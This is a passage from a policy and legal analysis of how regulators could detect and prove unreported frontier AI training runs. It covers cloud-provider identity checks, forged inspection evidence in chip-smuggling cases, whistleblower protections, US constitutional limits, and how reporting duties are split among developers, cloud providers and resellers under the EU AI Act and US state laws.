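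The contracting company's history can also expose it. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global had been inactive for ten years when it began using a vacant office suite with a false address to order chips. It then bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that such goods could not leave the country without a licence, so he could hardly claim not to know the rule.

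A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The register may instead name a nominee, who holds shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow their definition of a beneficial owner from a US Treasury rule of the time. It covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it.

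Suppose the developer's founder owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the affiliate. Multiplying the two stakes gives the founder 24% of the affiliate, just below the limit. But the founder controls the holding company and, through it, 40% of the affiliate's shares. Investigators therefore have to check who controls a company as well as who owns it.

Ownership does not show who directed the training, because an affiliate might rent its capacity to outsiders and the run could belong to one of those customers. The investigator has to find out who chose the model's design, supplied the data and started the jobs. Most of the evidence for this will be in the developer's and the affiliate's own files.

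The investigator can also work backwards from the finished model. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, a transfer of about 140 gigabytes to the developer's storage at the end of the run would be worth following up. If the investigator obtains a checkpoint from the affiliate's account, comparing it with the developer's model may show whether one came from the other. A close match would be strong evidence that it did, because even identical training procedures produce different parameters.

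When the developer owns the chips, the investigator has no cloud account to start from. They can ask who leases the building, who pays for the electricity and who bought the hardware. Serial numbers may link a chip to a sale, but Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip through the many small resellers around the world.

There are five links between the account and the organisation that received the model, and a mistake in any of them can lead to the wrong organisation. If each link is 90% likely to be right, and the links are independent, the probability that the whole chain is right is:

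0.90^5 ≈ 59%

At 98% per link, the probability that the whole chain holds is about 90%. Courts do not calculate proof this way, and real links are rarely independent. But the arithmetic shows the value of evidence that bypasses several links at once, such as a matching model or a witness from inside the developer.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

Know-your-customer checks (KYC) would collect some of this evidence before anyone needs it. Banks already have to carry out such checks to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim propose similar checks for customers whose compute use approaches a threshold, which they would first set at about the training compute of GPT-4. The cloud provider would:

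1. record the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number
2. identify its key staff and beneficial owners, with their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses
3. check these details against government registers
4. ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it
5. watch for changes, such as a contract that outgrows the stated project or activity that resembles training when the customer declared inference
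6. report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, and keep records of whom it accepted and refused.

The question about subletting matters most in the earlier example, because the cloud provider would have to look beyond the reseller. The high-risk profile could include customers that do not explain where their money comes from or that ask for far more compute than the leading models need.

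Egan and Heim expect identity details to be easy to obtain, because companies already give them to their banks. A customer's purpose is harder to verify, because the cluster type, network and chip-hours offer only clues. A developer that spreads its work over several companies could also keep each one below the threshold for the checks, unless the cloud provider's fraud controls connect them.

Avellar and Grunewald designed their enhanced checks for companies that export chips, but cloud providers could adapt them. The checks would apply to high-risk cases, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. The exporter would collect the buyer's full ownership structure, the names of its executives and the location of its computing sites. It would then screen this information against government lists of restricted parties, probably with a commercial service that searches corporate filings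 for hidden links. It would also sign a form confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any warning signs.

These services are limited by the quality of their data, and a complex corporate structure can defeat them. The check also happens before the sale, so it cannot detect a later change of owner or user.

Accredited, independent auditors would test whether the exporter had done this KYC work properly, looking for missing checks and for "self-blinding", which means deliberately avoiding awkward information. A government platform would compare the KYC reports with export licences and shipping records to find large buyers without a report. Without this comparison, exporters would decide for themselves which customers had crossed the reporting limit, and one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could leave some out. An audit of a cloud provider could use bills and chip allocations in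 the same way.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both the enhanced checks and the audits as "medium" in effectiveness. An auditor can confirm that a check took place without knowing whether the customer told the truth. They rate another check, comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, as "low" because a front company can choose a business that needs a lot of compute. This check would be even weaker against unreported training, since an AI company has an obvious reason to rent thousands of chips.

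### When the evidence is forged

An inspector who visits a site in person can also be deceived. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer of AI servers. The case concerns export controls, not compute reporting. The U.S. Department of Justice sets out the allegations in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

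Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to send servers with restricted chips to China without a licence. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false records that named it as the end user. A logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

The men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Supermicro's own compliance team. They allegedly moved serial-number labels onto some of the replicas and used them again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Avellar and Grunewald, who also draw on the indictment, add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

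One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial is due in 2027. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive when Tom's Hardware covered Sun's plea in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

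Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). A board-led investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Singapore is conducting its own inquiry. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had provided only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

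A serial-number check is weak if the person under inspection controls both the labels and the list. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet against names submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works, and examine the labels for tampering. A signed response from a powered-on chip would be better confirmation than a label. An invented job log or a replayed set of chip readings might be the equivalent of a replica server in a compute investigation.

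The prosecutors' account relies partly on security-camera footage and describes encrypted messages among the defendants. Nobody created either for an inspector to see, and such evidence is usually more credible than a file a company prepares after learning of an inquiry.

### What insiders can add

Large-scale forgery takes many people, and any of them could become a witness. Insiders can also explain what genuine records leave unclear. An engineer may know that four apparently separate jobs trained one model, or that the company left a cluster off its list of hardware. A finance manager may know why an affiliate signed the contract. Someone who attended the meeting where managers decided not to report a run can help distinguish evasion from an honest mistake.

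But insiders often know only part of the story, and some repeat rumours or hold grudges. A shareholders' lawsuit against Supermicro quotes a former employee on what was "widely known" in the company about an executive's departure, according to *Supermicro sued by shareholders* in Tom's Hardware. The company says the executive left voluntarily. An investigator should treat a statement like this as a lead and look for emails or witnesses that could confirm it.

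**European Union.** From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects employees, former employees and contractors, among others, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove it acted for another reason. The Commission's AI Office opened a secure online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

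**American states.** California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The accountant who pays the affiliate's invoices and the engineer who maintains the cluster might know most about a hidden run, but they may not qualify.

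California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations to the authorities. New York and Illinois have similar general laws, but the duties in their frontier AI laws do not begin until 2027.

Money can also encourage people to come forward. Egan and Heim describe a 2022 US law that increased the rewards for tips about money laundering. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 offers a comparable reward.

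### Constitutional limits in the United States

In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that the US government can probably require cloud providers to hand over objective figures on compute use, but probably cannot compel general access to customers' encrypted content or force providers to write tools to decrypt it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government and by private parties acting on its behalf. A cloud provider that investigates a customer for its own business reasons is not acting for the government, but a law that required it to search customers' data could change that. Lu thinks the 2024 US proposal for cloud providers would have avoided this problem because it covered only what providers already knew.

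The Fourth Amendment protects information only if a person can reasonably expect it to stay private. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1979 to the telephone numbers a caller dials, which the telephone company records for its own business. A customer's payment details and the chips and hours they use are similar, so Lu expects them to fall outside the amendment's protection. Lu treats encrypted content differently because the customer has deliberately hidden it.

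The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. The government can usually make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, as long as the burden is reasonable. A compute total should meet this test, but an opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not.

Lu argues that an order to write decryption software would compel speech, because code can express ideas and this code would contradict the cloud provider's public promises about privacy. The question arose in 2016, when the Federal Bureau of Investigation wanted Apple to write software to bypass an iPhone's security. The bureau got into the phone by other means, so the court never settled the question. Critics reply that encryption code is a functional tool, and courts do not protect all functional code as speech.

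The main argument against protecting encrypted content also rests on the third-party doctrine. A developer chooses to put its data on a cloud provider's machines, so the government could argue that the data deserve no more protection than billing records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because encrypting a text resembles translating it into another language. Some courts have also held that customers gave up their privacy when they accepted a service's terms, though other courts disagree.

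Lu replies that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital data. In a 2018 case about mobile-phone location records, the Court reasoned that people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone. This reply is less convincing for a company that can afford a frontier training run, because such a company has more choice about where to keep its data. Lu argues more convincingly that the doctrine covers information a customer reveals, and that a customer that encrypts its data and keeps the only key has not revealed the content to the cloud provider. Courts had not settled this question when Lu wrote.

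These arguments mainly concern general monitoring of customers. In a particular case, an investigator with enough evidence can ask a judge for a warrant, and the large cloud providers disclose customers' content under valid legal orders. But if the customer holds the only key, the provider can hand over only encrypted files. The investigator would then have to search the developer for the content, and the usage figures could help justify that search.

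### What would be enough

One credible warning should be enough to open an inquiry, whether it is an alarm, a mismatch between a developer's report and a cloud provider's bill, or a detailed account from an insider. Since many alarms may be false, the first requests should cover only who held the account, who paid and what the declared work was.

**A civil finding.** American civil cases usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, while the European Commission must support its decision with evidence that a court can review. In the earlier example, the Commission would have to show that the developer was the model's provider, that the compute went into one model, that the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP and that the developer did not notify it in time. The chips could perform at most 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would need evidence that utilisation was above about 33%.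 Together, bills, measured utilisation, payments from the developer to the affiliate and a matching model would probably be enough if the developer offered the model in the EU. The Commission would not have to prove a deliberate plan to hide the run.

To win a criminal conviction, American prosecutors have to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The EU Act and the three state laws rely on civil or administrative penalties, so a criminal case would need another offence, such as fraud, false statements or obstruction. The most useful evidence would be an internal forecast above the threshold, an instruction to keep the developer's name off the contract and a false answer to the regulator. A witness who could explain these documents would make them harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

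Even strong evidence may prove only part of a case. In November 2026, a jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The jury acquitted Huawei of obstruction and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise. Huawei plans to appeal. Similarly, in a compute case, proof that the affiliate's manager lied to a cloud provider would not show that the developer's leaders knew.

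## Dividing responsibility among developer, cloud provider and customer

Once investigators know which organisations took part in an unreported run, they have to establish which of them had a duty to report it and what each one knew. Current AI laws require only the developer to report. Writers who want cloud providers and customers to share that duty borrow from export control and banking, where regulators have long dealt with suppliers that ignore warning signs and customers that split up transactions to avoid reporting.

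### Who counts as the developer

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's provider has to notify the European Commission, whose guidelines explain who counts as the provider when several companies share the work. If company A has company B train a model and then offers it in the EU under A's own name, A is the provider. In the earlier example, the developer would be the provider even if the affiliate did all the technical work. A website that only hosts the finished model is not a provider.

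When a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinating organisation, but it can be the consortium itself. Suppose three laboratories each contribute 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP to one model. Their combined compute takes the model over the EU threshold, so the coordinator would normally have to notify the Commission, even though no laboratory crossed the threshold alone. This is harder to apply to decentralised training, where there may be no coordinator.

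The duty can also pass to a company that had no part in the training. A developer outside the EU might sell its model to a software company, also outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The developer is normally the provider. But if it has clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, the software company becomes the provider and may have to report training compute that it has no means of calculating.

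California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as the person who trained the model or started to train it, regardless of who later sells it. A contractor that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model for a client may therefore be a frontier developer. The law does not specify whether a client that paid for the training and gave the instructions has also "trained" the model.

SB 53 defines affiliates as companies that control one another or share a controlling owner. It adds up their revenue to decide whether a frontier developer is large, but has no similar rule for their compute. If a group with revenue of $1 billion sets up a subsidiary with no income to train a frontier model, the subsidiary is still a large frontier developer. But if two subsidiaries each do half the training, each may have used fewer than 10^26 operations. California would then have to argue that the parent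 company, which directed both, trained the model. New York and Illinois could rely on their rule about groups acting in concert.

### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that trains it further with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider. Because the original was classified as a systemic risk, the modified version is too, and the company has to notify the Commission even though its own training was below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

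The test compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model, because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, a modest change to a large model could count even if a thorough change to a small one did not. The Commission expects that few modifications currently use a third as much compute as the original training.

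Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 0.33 × 10^23 FLOP if it does not. A company that added 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP to the model above would be its provider only if it could not find out the true total, so modifiers have a good reason to ask for it.

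Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only their own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The additional duties for models with systemic risk still apply.

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just above the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and an independent company adds 0.2 × 10^25. The final model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is 22% of the original compute, so the second company is not a provider. The original developer did not do the extra training. On a plain reading, neither has to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model. The gap closes at about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, where the addition reaches a third even if the original model was just under the threshold.

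A developer cannot use this gap by handing its later training to a friendly company, because the rule covers only modifiers that are distinct from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. When this is unclear, the Commission considers who controls the model's parameters.

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that a person has used or intends to use, so a company that modified another company's frontier model with 0.5 × 10^26 operations would probably not qualify.

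### Degrees of fault

A missing report can be a breach under one standard of fault but not under another. The table applies five common standards to the developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and sent no notice.

| Standard | What an investigator has to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict duty | A report was due and did not arrive | The total exceeded 10^25 FLOP |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful company would have known | Nobody compared the team's logs with the affiliate's invoices |
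| Knowledge | The company knew the facts | A manager received a forecast of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Wilful blindness | The company suspected the facts and avoided confirming them | A manager who expected a reportable total told staff not to calculate it |
| Intent | The company acted in order to prevent a report | The developer split the run so that nobody else would see the total |

Under the AI Act, the duty to notify applies regardless of fault, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer that miscounted despite taking reasonable care could therefore avoid a fine, but its model would still be subject to the systemic-risk duties. SB 53 does not specify a state of mind for failing to publish a required document, so good faith would probably affect the size of a penalty more than whether a violation is found.

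American criminal law treats wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that merely neglected to add up its invoices would not be wilfully blind under that test.

What a company knows is less clear when each employee knows only some of the facts. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, accepting that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to prove an intention to deceive. In a compute case, logs from one department and invoices from another might together prove that the company knew the total compute used, but evidence of intent would probably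 have to come from particular people.

### Red flags in export control

US export rules restrict who may receive advanced AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are not responsible for what happens after a reseller takes over, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts.

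A red flag is a sign that a transaction may be improper, such as a buyer that will not explain what the goods are for. Without a red flag, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says. If there is one, the seller has to inquire, and if its doubts remain, it should decline the sale or submit the facts to BIS, which enforces these rules. The seller also must not "self-blind" by preventing relevant information from reaching it.

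These rules cover goods, but renting out computing time is a service. BIS did not regard cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department partly addressed the problem with a policy statement warning exporters that they may need a licence if they know a foreign cloud provider will use their chips to train models for companies headquartered in China, and that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Separate guidance listed red flags for chip orders, such as a data centre that lacks the power or cooling to run the chips.

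The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. The US House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the power would apply only if use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

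The bill was still in the Senate when BIS issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The rule aims to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which usually takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. A cloud provider might argue in court that BIS lacked the authority to issue it. When two senators introduced their version of the bill, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said that the existing export law "does not explicitly address remote access".

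Suppliers have already reacted to the prospect of liability. Mint cites a report that Nvidia warned buyers about the bill and indicated it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. These measures concern who may use the chips, and do not appear to require anyone to report a domestic customer's training compute.

### Splitting deposits in banking

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The customer does not file a report, but under section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, a customer who splits up a transaction to prevent the bank's report commits an offence, even if the money is legal. It is also an offence to help someone else do so, or to cause the bank to file a false report for the same purpose.

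In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that structuring, or splitting cash payments to avoid a report, was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino and the banks would have to report cash payments above $10,000, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for smaller amounts. A jury convicted him without having to find that he knew this was illegal. The Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four because the law then punished only those who acted "willfully". Congress removed that requirement for structuring offences later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a customer knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to prevent the report.

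Seferis and Fist compare compute structuring to splitting deposits. But splitting a deposit can prevent the only report that anyone would have filed, whereas a developer that splits a training run still has to notify the Commission. An offence of compute structuring would matter more if cloud providers also had to report, because splitting a run could then prevent their reports.

The Supreme Court observed that people may split deposits for reasons unrelated to the government, such as hiding their wealth from a former spouse. Similarly, a developer might split a training run across cloud providers to keep any that also train models from working out its plans. A fair offence would therefore require proof that the developer meant to prevent a report.

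### A rule that combines the two approaches

No current law applies both approaches to training compute. A combined rule could work as follows:

- The developer reports the model's total compute, as in the EU.
- A cloud provider identifies its largest customers, reports those above a set amount of compute and inquires into red flags.
- A reseller has the same duties towards its own clients.
- A customer answers the cloud provider's questions truthfully and does not split or disguise work to prevent a report.

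The duties of cloud providers and resellers resemble those in the unfinished US proposal of 2024, but would cover domestic customers too. The ban on splitting comes from banking law. The five cases below compare this proposed rule with current law.

### A developer splits a run among unaware cloud providers

Suppose the developer divides its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into four equal stages and rents chips for each from a different cloud provider. Under EU law, it must submit one notice for the whole model. It cannot call each stage a separate model, because the European Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model. The cloud providers have not broken any reporting law, whether or not they knew about the split.

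Under the proposed rule, a cloud provider that saw one ordinary job and no red flags would also be blameless, like a bank clerk who accepts a single deposit of $9,000. The developer would commit a further offence if it split the work among four cloud providers to prevent a report. It might claim that none of them had enough free chips, or that it was looking for the best price, so prosecutors would need messages or witnesses to show its purpose. They could also charge a consultant who knowingly arranged the split, whereas the AI Act's duty to notify applies only to the model provider.

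### A reseller hides its client

A reseller that conceals its client does not breach the AI Act or the state laws, although it may be liable for fraud or breach of contract if it lied to the cloud provider. The developer must still file its own report. Export law is stricter about hardware, since even a foreign reseller is liable if it diverts chips to a prohibited buyer. How far this liability extends to resellers of computing time now depends on the details of BIS's rule on remote access.

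The proposed rule would require the reseller to identify its client and would prohibit it from knowingly passing on a false name. If the client had deceived the reseller as well, the reseller's responsibility would depend on whether it had ignored warning signs.

The cloud provider could also be at fault. If a reseller wants 16,000 chips for ten weeks for a single client it refuses to name, the provider has an obvious reason to be suspicious, and renting out the chips anyway is a failure to inquire. A provider that asks for documents and checks them properly has done its duty, even if a skilled forger deceives it.

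### A cloud provider ignores its own alarms

Suppose a customer declares only inference, but the cloud provider's software flags the account as training every day for three weeks and nobody responds. Current reporting laws do not require the provider to look for training or to tell anyone about it. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports would be voluntary.

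Under the proposed rule, the alarms would be red flags, so the cloud provider would have to inquire. If it inquired carefully and recorded its conclusion, it would have a good defence even if that conclusion was wrong. If managers had told staff not to open the alarms, they would have deliberately kept the company from learning the facts.

A rule that punished cloud providers only for ignoring alarms would give them a reason not to install detectors. Banking law avoids this problem by requiring banks to have a monitoring programme, and a compute rule would need a similar minimum monitoring requirement for large clusters.

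### An affiliate abroad signs the contract

When a foreign affiliate signs the contract and trains the model on the developer's behalf, the developer is still the provider under EU law if it markets the model in the EU under its own name. Under California law, the affiliate might be the frontier developer, and the group's revenue could make it a large frontier developer. The state would then have to enforce the law against a foreign company or prove that its parent trained the model.

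American export authorities have similar difficulties abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict someone and get them extradited. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips that foreign companies own may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators need company records and perhaps access to the site.

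The proposed rule would require the cloud provider to find out who directs the affiliate's work and report that organisation as well, regardless of the nationality of the company that signs.

### A developer underreports a run in its own data centre

When the developer owns the chips, it is the only party involved in the training run that can be at fault. If it uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but claims 0.95 × 10^25 and sends no notice, it has breached the AI Act. The Commission can fine it if the undercount was negligent or deliberate.

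If the developer reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total was 4.0 × 10^25, the Commission at least knows about the model and can enforce the systemic-risk duties. But the notice is still inaccurate, and it could mislead the Commission if the developer argues that its model is harmless, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

The proposed rule would add little when a developer is its own cloud provider, because the developer would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues compare this to a corporation that runs its own bank. Strict duties are easier to justify here because the developer holds all the records. A law could require it to keep chip-hour logs and treat missing logs as a violation, even without proof that anyone meant to hide a run.

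### The case for the developer

The best argument for placing the main duty on the developer is that the developer has the most knowledge and control. It chooses the model's size, knows how much compute it has used at every site and benefits from the model. It has to plan its compute anyway, so reporting the total takes little extra work.

A developer's duty can also be harder to escape by moving abroad than a cloud provider's. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that offer models in the EU, so a developer that trains a model in another country is still covered if it wants to offer the model there. A cloud provider's duty depends on whether a government has authority over the company or its data centre, so a customer may be able to avoid it by moving a computing job to another country, which is much easier than giving up a market.

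The main objection to relying on the developer's own reports is that the developer has the most to gain from a false one. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may be unreliable because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Placing heavier duties on the developer would not solve this if nobody could check its figures.

### The case for the cloud provider

Cloud providers can be an independent source of information. There are few of them for a regulator to supervise, and each may serve several developers. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They point out that governments already use private companies this way. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding.

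Cloud providers can also act during a training run. Heim and Egan note that a cloud provider can limit or cut off access at any time, while a company that exports a chip loses control of it. Heim and colleagues think such enforcement would need new legal powers, clear criteria for cutting off a customer and a process for appeals.

A cloud provider does not know the total compute for a run that also uses other companies' chips, and it may not be independent of its customers. Heim and colleagues cite the close financial ties in 2024 between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic. They suggest rules to keep cloud providers independent enough of their customers, and possibly the use of competition law against the closest partnerships.

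Compliance costs could be hardest on small cloud providers and so strengthen the largest ones. A high reporting threshold would limit the burden, because few customers rent the roughly 32,500 H100 chips needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A threshold low enough to catch split runs, like that of Seferis and Fist, would affect many more innocent customers.

A compute total reveals little about a customer, but foreign customers may not trust a cloud provider that reports to the US government. According to Heim and colleagues, the government used intelligence law in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. The EU's highest court has also struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American cloud providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government,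 which might then share some of the information.

If only one country imposes these duties, customers may rent chips elsewhere, and the government could lose track of the riskiest projects. In 2023, Heim and Egan argued against a complete ban on renting controlled chips to China, partly for a similar reason. They expected a ban to send business to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own technology. They preferred to restrict particular organisations already on a government list.

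An international agreement would reduce this problem. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would export advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry, and it would work only while the members kept their lead in chips.

### The case for both

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers' duties to supplement those of developers. A regulator could then compare the developer's account of a training run with the cloud provider's. To hide an undercount, the developer would have to deceive the cloud provider or persuade it to lie.

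Requiring both the developer and the cloud provider to report costs more than requiring only one of them to, and each might assume that the other will report. A law can reduce both problems by asking each company only for facts it knows firsthand. The developer would report the total compute used to train the model, while the cloud provider would report the customer's identity, how many chips the customer used and for how many hours. The cloud provider should not be responsible for a mistake in the developer's calculation.

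Dividing responsibility between the developer and the cloud provider is stronger than giving a duty to only one of them, but the main duty should remain with the developer because only the developer can know the total compute used. It is reasonable to hold cloud providers to a strict duty to keep bills and chip records, which they already have. A cloud provider should be liable for a customer's deception only if it knew, ignored a red flag or deliberately avoided finding out. Broader liability might lead it to refuse lawful customers whose work it could not fully understand.

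Cloud providers would need supervision too. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks and a registry of chip sales, and suggest that governments might license companies that run large clusters. These measures could also cover developers that own their chips and so have no cloud provider to report on them.

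## Investigation, penalties and deterrence

Under current AI laws, a regulator can penalise only the developer for failing to report a training run. Whether the penalty deters the developer depends on how likely the regulator is to prove the breach and how the penalty compares with the gain from hiding the run. The European Commission can impose much larger fines than any American state, but it has less power to obtain records from a cloud provider.

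### How an EU case would proceed

The Commission's AI Office can start an inquiry on its own initiative, for instance after a press report or an insider's tip. It can also act on an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) says that at least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree. The alert must give the facts and a point of contact at the model's provider, so the panel needs to know whose model it is and could not send an alert based on unusual power readings at an anonymous data centre alone.

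Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its provider. But the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the duty to notify is in Article 52. A company that suspected a provider had failed to notify would have to complain about a related breach, such as inadequate technical documentation.

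If the panel noticed that the example developer's model performs as well as models trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP but is missing from the European Commission's public list, the AI Office would probably begin with an informal talk. The Commission calls such "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

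Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider for its technical documentation and anything else necessary to assess compliance. That could include job lists, measured utilisation, cloud bills and contracts with affiliates. The request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer. If the provider's lawyers reply, the provider is still responsible for what they write.

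A direct question from the Commission makes an undercount harder to excuse as a mistake. The example developer could say that it left out 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP of later training because it misread the rules. That excuse is much weaker if the Commission then asks for all the compute used after pre-training and the developer omits it again. The Commission could also fine the developer for the incomplete answer without proving that the total crossed the threshold.

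**Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can examine the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, extends this access to the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts can have as much access as the provider's own employees, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record the experts' work.

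This would only partly reveal the training compute. With access to the parameters, the experts could count them. If a dense model has 70 billion, the design formula gives the number of training tokens at which pre-training alone would cross the EU threshold:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 24 trillion tokens

The Commission would still need the training records, because the parameters do not show how many tokens the developer used, and the machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it.

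**Corrective measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 52, so it seems unable to use that clause to demand a late notification. This should matter little in practice, since the Commission can ask for the compute figure under Article 91 and designate the model without a notification.

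In an urgent case, the Commission can take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A missing notification would probably not meet that test without evidence that the model was dangerous.

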